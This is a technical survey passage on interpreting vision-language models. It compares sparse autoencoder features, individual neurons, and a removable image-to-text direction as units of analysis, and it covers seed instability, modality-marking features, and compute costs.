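### Features in shared embedding spaces

Papadimitriou and colleagues studied models that map images and text into a shared vector space, such as CLIP and SigLIP. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 600,000 vectors from COCO. In all four models, most features had modality scores near 0 or 1. Weighted by average activation, single-modality features made up nearly all of the total.

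That seems odd for models trained to place matching images and texts close together. The sparsity rule is part of the explanation. The team used each feature's direction as a classifier to separate images from text, and many directions did little better than guessing. A direction can treat the two modalities almost alike while the feature still activates for only one. Suppose a "dog" feature scores 0.42 on a dog photograph and 0.38 on the sentence "a dog", and the smallest score in the top $k$ is 0.40 in both cases. The photograph activates the feature and the sentence does not, although their scores differ by only 0.04. Reading the scores before the top-k step would show which features get their modality label from the cut-off.

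To find image and text features that work together, the team calculated a bridge score by multiplying the average product of the two features' activations on matching inputs by the cosine similarity of their directions. For example, if the average product is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.6, the bridge score is 0.12. One visual feature for surfboards connects in this way to a group of related text features.

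In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) identify a second cause. They trained separate SAEs on image vectors and text vectors, then matched features that activated together on paired inputs. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had an activation correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58. An SAE with enough features does best by giving each direction its own feature, so it splits one concept into a visual feature and a textual one.

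Lee and colleagues calculate, for a simplified SAE, how much information is lost when a single feature has to represent both directions. The best shared direction lies halfway between the two. If their similarity is $\rho$, the reconstruction loses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of each vector's squared length, which is 21% for baseball. An SAE with too few features merges directions that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept. Dead features make this more likely because they reduce the number that the SAE can use.

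Keeping the two SAEs separate and matching their features afterwards worked better in CLIP. The matched features identified the right caption for an image on the first attempt 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single shared SAE and 7.1% for the better of two methods that force alignment during training. Researchers looking for multimodal concepts should therefore search for pairs of features as well as single ones.

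Image and text may share more features inside a language backbone than in these embedding models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the top 1% of SAE features for images and for text about the same ImageNet class in LLaVA 1.5, and found consistent overlap for most of the classes it examined. It presents this as a preliminary, qualitative result.

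### Objections to searching features

Features may not be much easier to interpret than neurons. In *Line of Sight*, a 2025 study of LLaVA-NeXT, human raters found SAE features only slightly more interpretable than neurons, and both were highly interpretable throughout the model. The two differed more in modality, with far more neurons than features responding only to text. The multimodal share of both rose towards the later layers.

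**Training requirements.** Someone must train an SAE before there are features to search, and each SAE covers one position in the network. For LLaVA-NeXT 8B, whose token vectors have 4,096 numbers, an SAE with 131,072 features has about 1.07 billion weights. One for each of the 32 layers would bring the total to 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model has. Training can also take a lot of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used 8 billion tokens for each SAE on a small text model. Running LLaVA on that many tokens would take 6.6 days on the machine assumed for the earlier estimates, not counting the training of the SAE itself.

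Starting from an SAE already trained on the language backbone takes less data. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapted such SAEs with 50,000 image-question pairs, which the same machine would process in 42 minutes. Labelling the features takes additional time. Lanza and colleagues needed about 30 hours on two H100 GPUs to label 5,000, so labelling all 131,072 would take about a month if the time grows in proportion.

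**Random seeds.** SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one between pairs of such SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the same counterpart. Only 30% of features were shared in an SAE with 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. In the small text model, 42% were shared, and about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of eight others. Top-k SAEs were less consistent than those trained with a sparsity penalty, and larger SAEs were less consistent than smaller ones. Unmatched features often had a clear meaning, so a single SAE can miss real concepts.

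The most active features are more stable across seeds, at least in embedding spaces. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five seeds and found an average similarity of 0.16 between matched features, but 0.92 for the 512 most active ones, which carry about 99% of the total activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unstable features lie in regions that recur across seeds. Different SAEs divide the same region in different ways, and each unstable feature has little effect alone. A label such as "multimodal" is therefore more convincing if a matching feature in a second SAE gets the same label. A neuron search doesn't have this problem, because repeating it doesn't change the neurons.

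**Features that track modality itself.** Image tokens and text tokens differ in ways unrelated to their content. In the PaliGemma experiments, the image always filled the first 1,024 positions, and Shanbhag and colleagues found that the last layer changed text vectors much more than image vectors. Squared error gives more weight to long vectors, so an SAE can reduce its loss by using a few features to mark that a token comes from an image, appears early, or has a long vector. These features would get a perfect modality score without representing anything in the image.

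*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found features of this kind in every model it tested. The strongest single-modality features were small variations on one constant offset for their modality. Researchers can look for such features by checking which ones fire on nearly every image token. They can also put the caption before the image and see whether a "visual" feature still fires on the image tokens or fires on whatever now occupies their old positions.

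The training tokens also affect what an SAE learns. When *Multimodal Model Diffing* adapted its SAEs, those trained on text tokens alone had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original language features. Those trained on image tokens shifted more in the early layers, where image tokens are unlike anything in the language model's training. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on image tokens also learn more slowly and never reach as low an error. If an SAE reconstructs image tokens poorly, an apparent shortage of visual features may come from the SAE rather than the model.

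### One direction between image and text

A plainer approach needs no SAE. The researcher averages the vectors of the text tokens and of the image tokens at some layer, then takes the direction from one average to the other:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}}\rVert}$$

To test whether the model uses this direction, the researcher removes it from every token vector $h$:

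$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 completely removes a token's component along $v$. If the averages are (3, 1) for text and (0, 5) for images, the difference is (3, −4), and scaling it to unit length gives $v$ = (0.6, −0.8). A token at (2, 1) has a component of 0.4 along $v$, and removing that component moves the token to (1.76, 1.32).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, applied this to ten multimodal models while they answered questions in text alone. Some questions lend themselves to picturing a scene, such as following directions on a grid, while others only require rules, such as evaluating logical expressions. In Chameleon-7B, a model that represents images and words in one vocabulary, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6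 points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6 points.

In Chameleon-7B, none of 101 random directions did as much selective damage as the real direction. Other directions that removed as much of the vectors' squared length over the first eight layers changed the gap between the two kinds of task by −1.9 points on average, compared with +15.2 for the real direction. The 33-point gap at the layer with the largest effect is probably somewhat inflated, however, because that layer was picked from a scan over layers.

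The meaning of the direction is less certain. Removing it from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text model, lowered the navigation score by only 2.0 points, which suggests that image training created the dependence in Chameleon. The text models behind Qwen3-VL already showed a gap of 18.5 to 34 points, so image training only strengthened an existing dependence in Qwen3-VL. A direction calculated from the difference between image and text tokens can therefore affect the performance of a model that was never trained on images.

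The method also failed in several cases. In Chameleon-30B, the usual direction had no selective effect, and the team had to average over complete image-text sequences to find one that did. In Emu3, the direction from the vocabulary vectors didn't work, so they calculated a new one at each layer. BAGEL and Janus-Pro use separate pathways to understand and generate images. Removing the direction for understanding caused general damage because it overlapped with the largest components of the token vectors. The understanding pathway still contained spatial information that a classifier could read. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't always use the information it encodes.

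### Choosing between neurons, features and directions

| Question | Suitable unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights should an edit, a pruning step or a training method change? | Neuron | Each neuron has its own row and column in the weight matrices |
| Does the model represent a concept in images, in text or in both? | SAE feature, or a matched pair of features | A feature can separate concepts that share neurons |
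| Does the model rely on the general difference between image and text tokens? | Direction | It takes two averages per layer and no extra training |

NeuPAT has to identify neurons because it freezes particular weights, and a polysemantic neuron that handles both text and images still needs protection. Testing whether LLaVA has one doughnut concept shared by text and images or a separate one for each requires features, ideally from two SAEs trained with different seeds. A direction can't show this because it averages over all concepts.

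The direction $v$ can also be used to check individual neurons. The dot product of a neuron's column with $v$ measures how far the neuron moves a token towards the text side or the image side each time it fires. Since $v$ points from the image average to the text average, a negative dot product means a push towards the image side. A neuron that fires on almost every image token and has a strongly negative dot product probably helps to mark the token as part of an image. If many of the neurons labelled visual fit this description, a researcher can remove them before generating explanations or training an SAE. The remaining neurons are more likely to respond to what the pictures show.
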